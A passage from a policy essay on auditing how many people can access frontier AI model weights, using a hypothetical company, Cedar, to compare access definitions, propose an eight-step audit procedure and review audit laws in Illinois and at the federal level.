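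**Degree of access.** PCI DSS gets 2 because its totals of 52 and 383 count different things, so Cedar could publish both. NIST gets 1 because it clearly covers administrators but lets the company decide whether researchers count. The nuclear rule gets 1 because it is clear about the named jobs but unclear about group C, which is most of Cedar's roster. The EU code separates direct users from the people who control access, but it gets only 1 because it doesn't define how much hardening is enough. Anthropic's wording gets 0 because one phrase can produce a count of 52, 157 or 457.

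**Date or period.** None of the definitions sets a common reporting date, so none scores 2. PCI DSS and the EU code each score 1 because they require a check at least every six months. Anthropic's wording scores 1 because it covers both people who have access now and people who can request it later. A count in one of its risk reports would also be dated, because the current policy requires each report to describe the company as of a day no more than 30 days before publication. NIST scores 0 because the company chooses how often to review its list. The nuclear rule scores 0 because its authorisations last for years and its job list has no regular date for a count.

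On evidence, NIST and PCI DSS both score 2 because they produce lists of accounts and approvals that an assessor can compare with the systems, although under NIST she could confirm a count of either 43 or 83. The nuclear rule scores 1 because an assessor could confirm from records who holds the named jobs, but would need a technical test to show whether group C belongs on the list. The EU code also scores 1 because it requires a register of every stored copy, but requires an independent review only if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

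Anthropic's wording also gets 1 for evidence. Anthropic requires a second approval for access to the weights, which should leave records that support a count of 52 but not a count of 457. The policy also requires an outside review about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not results. According to rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten security controls it listed and didn't identify which six, so readers of the August report can't tell how complete the approval rule is.

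Adding the scores treats all five tests as equally important, which they may not be. The boundary probably matters most for comparing companies, so a reader might want to count it three times. PCI DSS would then still lead with 10 points, followed by the nuclear rule with 9, the EU code with 7, NIST with 4 and Anthropic's wording with 3. However, neither PCI DSS headcount includes the 80 technicians who could remove a drive from Cedar's servers.

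## How an auditor could check a common count

None of the definitions applied to Cedar covers everyone who could take its weights, but an auditor could follow a procedure that combines parts of three of them. The eight steps below are invented, as Cedar is. The search for copies comes from PCI DSS, the lists of accounts and roles come from SP 800-53, and the focus on what a job would let someone do comes from the US nuclear rules.

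| Step | Evidence | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every stored copy of the weights | Register of copies, backup inventories, a search of storage | Missing a forgotten copy |
| 2. Fix a date | Dated snapshots of every system | Combining exports from different days |
| 3. Export the permissions on each copy | Exports that the auditor watches staff make | Missing permissions that a file inherits from its folder or cloud account |
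| 4. Resolve groups and roles to named people | Group memberships, register of user IDs | Overlooking groups inside other groups |
| 5. Add people who can grant themselves access | Rights over logins, encryption keys and deployed code | Stopping the search too early |
| 6. Add people with physical access | Badge records for the rooms that hold the machines | Leaving out badges that a landlord or cloud company issues |
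| 7. Reconcile the names with staff and contractor lists | Payroll, supplier contracts, lists of leavers | Leaving out contractors who are on nobody's list |
| 8. Test a sample by attempting access under supervision | Recorded results of each attempt | Trying only the routes the company knows about |

Finding every copy matters most, because an auditor who misses a copy will also miss anyone who can reach only that one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that developers keep many models, including versions saved during training, variants tuned for particular customers, and weights sent to a data centre that a customer controls. The auditor could start with the EU code's register of copies and test it by searching storage for very large files, and by checking network logs for large transfers in case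 somebody has split a copy into small pieces.

If Cedar knows the date of the count in advance, it can also lower the count by removing 30 researchers' access the evening before and restoring it afterwards. To prevent this, the auditor could wait until a quarter has ended and then pick one of its days at random, provided that Cedar's systems keep a history of permissions. She should also record how many people had access at any time in the past year.

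Permissions often belong to groups, which makes it easy to miscount people. Cedar's export might show that a research group can read the weights, and that the group consists of 34 named people and an evaluation team. The team has nine members, three of whom are also among the 34, so the correct count is 40 researchers. An auditor who ignored the team would report 34, and one who forgot the overlap would report 43.

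The auditor will find it harder to decide where to stop adding people who can grant themselves access. An administrator who can edit the research group could add herself to it. A help-desk worker who can reset the administrator's password could log in as her, and somebody else can presumably reset the help-desk worker's password. A workable rule would count anyone who could get to the weights alone, using rights they already have and without a colleague's approval. The auditor should then add Cedar's six key custodians, who could steal the weights only with a partner.

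For physical access, the auditor needs to know which doors each badge opens as well as who has gone through them. Cedar's 30 guards stay outside the server rooms, but their badges might open the doors in case of fire. If so, the guards have physical access and the count should include them.

In the final step, employees try to open the weights from their own accounts while the auditor watches, much as an assessor under SP 800-53A tests a safeguard by operating it. They could use a decoy file with the same permissions, so nobody has to open the real weights. The sample should include people who supposedly have no access. If Cedar has 1,500 such employees and 15 of them can in fact open the files, testing 60 at random gives a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 15, and testing 300 gives a 97% chance. Software can check everyone's recorded permissions much faster, so the manual attempts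 are mainly useful for finding ways to reach the weights that the records don't show.

### Separate lines instead of one total

The auditor should report the results on separate lines. The table shows Cedar's figures and how they would change if its 40 researchers with read access moved behind the restricted interface.

| Line | Today | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| People who can read the weights directly | 52 | 12 |
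| People who can grant access or unlock the files | 31 | 31 |
| People who can only run jobs on the weights | 300 | 340 |
| People with unescorted physical access | 80 | 80 |
| Software accounts that can read the weights | 15 | 15 |

The four lines for people add up to 463 in both columns, so a reader who saw only the total wouldn't notice that far fewer people could read the files. The groups also pose different risks. A researcher who can read the weights may be able to copy them today, but someone who runs jobs would have to exploit a flaw in the interface, and a technician would have to get past the encryption. RAND's caps apply to particular kinds of access, so nobody could compare Cedar's 463 with them.

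Nobody at Cedar belongs on two lines, but a real storage administrator might be able to read the files, change other people's permissions and walk into the server room. The auditor should count her on all three lines and also report the number of distinct people. On the line for running jobs, the auditor should note how much data each person can take out, because 30 people with no limit could be a greater risk than 300 who can each remove one gigabyte a month.

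Software accounts need their own line because one person may control dozens of them. But counting them separately can miss people who have access through those accounts. A researcher who can tell a coding agent to copy the weights has read access in practice, even if only the agent's account has permission to open them. She belongs on the line for direct access unless another control would block the copy.

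### Ways to defeat the count

A company could lower the count on a line by moving people into a category that nobody reports. Cedar could reclassify 50 technicians as escorted visitors, or transfer some researchers to a contractor whose staff it doesn't count. To prevent this, the auditor could require Cedar to put every employee, contractor and regular visitor either on a line or on a list of people without access. Cedar would also report how many people had moved between categories since the last count, and why.

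The auditor would need the power to reject Cedar's categories. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only confirming the company's, and to widen an audit if they find something unexpected. They warn that a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance, and Alder's count of 13 privileged users is a fair example.

Outsourced staff are harder to count because the developer may not know how many there are. Under PCI DSS, a company that outsources its payment systems is still responsible for ensuring that the other firm protects the card data, according to the PCI Security Standards Council. A similar rule for weights could require Cedar to get a figure from each supplier, preferably one that the supplier's auditor had checked. A large cloud company might refuse, since the same technicians may look after machines for thousands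 of customers. Cedar should then report that supplier's figure as unknown, not zero.

If a developer denies access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences, as existing auditing standards allow. An auditor checking a count might then assume that everyone with a badge for the building could reach the machines. That would probably overstate the number, which would give Cedar a reason to press its supplier for a more accurate one.

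A published figure could help an attacker choose a target. A spy might prefer a developer where 300 people can read the weights to one where 30 can. Very small numbers could reveal more. If Cedar reported that three people could copy a model, an outsider might be able to guess their names from job titles online. Cedar could instead publish "fewer than ten" or release its figures six months late. These precautions seem sufficient for most lines, since an attacker could already assume that a large developer has some researchers and administrators worth approaching.

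If they aren't sufficient, the company could report exact numbers in confidence to a regulator. Companies that sign the EU code already give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to what they send, as Samwald and colleagues set out. The public would then have to trust the regulator to notice a bad number and act on it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish ranges and give the regulator the exact figures.

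A low count doesn't show that the remaining access is well protected. By Sella Nevo's method, 50 people who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights pose less risk than 20 who each have a 2% chance, so better vetting and monitoring can plausibly matter more than a shorter list. The auditor should therefore publish findings on encryption, approvals and monitoring alongside the count, and no one should rank companies by the count alone.

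### What auditors would be able to see

To follow the eight steps, an auditor needs records that developers normally keep private. Brundage and colleagues list information a developer might share, including system logs, access controls, earlier compliance reviews, staff interviews, and walkthroughs that follow a process from start to finish. The list doesn't include a head count, but an auditor could build one from these records.

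How much she saw would depend on the depth of the audit. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4:

- **AAL-1** typically takes a few weeks and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, so they could do little more than repeat its count.
- **AAL-2** takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors interview security staff and rely mainly on direct evidence, but they assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them.
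- **AAL-3** lasts several years and gives auditors authority to examine any system, process or decision.
- **AAL-4** adds unannounced inspections, logs that reveal tampering, and several independently chosen audit teams.

Both of the higher audit levels could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain. They cover audits of safety and security as a whole, so a count alone should cost much less.

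Most of the eight steps would fit within AAL-2, but the search for copies would not, because a sample of Cedar's systems could easily miss the one server with an old version of the model. An auditor who suspected Cedar of hiding a copy would need something closer to AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues thought might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. If developers stop at AAL-1, an audit will add very little to a published count.

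Auditors can become a security risk. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, examined this problem in a report on secure third-party access to frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work at the company's offices or on devices the company monitors. They also mention the "clean rooms" that firms use to share secrets during mergers. A count needs less protection than many other audits because the auditor can work from permissions and badge records without access to the weights.

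*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends having an outsider assess whether a company follows its own safety framework. Such a review would help check a count only if the framework defined access precisely. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers audit teams that are in-house, outsourced or both. An in-house team could update the count every month, whereas monthly updates would be expensive for an outside auditor. But Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough on their own, so an outsider would still have to check the results.

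#### The Illinois audit law

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. Neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must have an audit every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer may require her to read them on its premises and restrict her note-taking. A developer that doesn't get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

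The Act requires each developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company, but it doesn't require a count of people with access. The auditor then assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it complies with the framework. If Cedar committed in its framework to letting no more than 60 people read the weights, the auditor would have a clear reason to count them. She might examine only a few approvals if Cedar had committed just to "strict access controls".

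Confidential reporting is also weaker in Illinois than under the EU code. The developer publishes a redacted audit report and sends the same version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact what it must to protect its cybersecurity, and can make the same redactions if the officials ask for access to the report. Cedar has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, but it could argue for withholding the number from the officials as well as the public.

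#### Federal plans

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. None of the published deadlines covers access to weights, and if each company writes its own standard, the auditors could be checking against different definitions of who has access.

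A law could go further. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, described a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Licensing would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient auditor, particularly if the licence specified how to count. Mandatory audits have some industry support. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed one such plan.

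### Who could do the work

Counting the people with access is a familiar job for auditors, because an AI developer's login systems and badge readers work much like a bank's. Security assessors who already review card companies could probably do most of it, with help from somebody who knows how developers store and run models. Auditors may struggle to judge whether a new model is dangerous, which is a less familiar job. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

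Brundage and colleagues list AI assessment organisations, accounting firms, law firms, penetration-testing firms and government bodies as possible auditors or subcontractors. To check a count, an accounting or security firm could reconcile the lists while penetration testers tried to access the weights. A single lead auditor should take responsibility for the result and see the testers' findings, even if the developer hired the testers separately. Otherwise, the testers might find a way to access the weights that isn't reflected in the published count.

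Paying the auditor is another difficulty. Illinois forbids developers from tying payment to the results, but Brundage and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope that a favourable report will bring more work. A common test in other fields is whether one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House agreement, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each, which exceeds both thresholds. A security firm that also worked for banks and retailers could pass much more easily, and could better afford to lose Cedar as a client over a number Cedar disliked.
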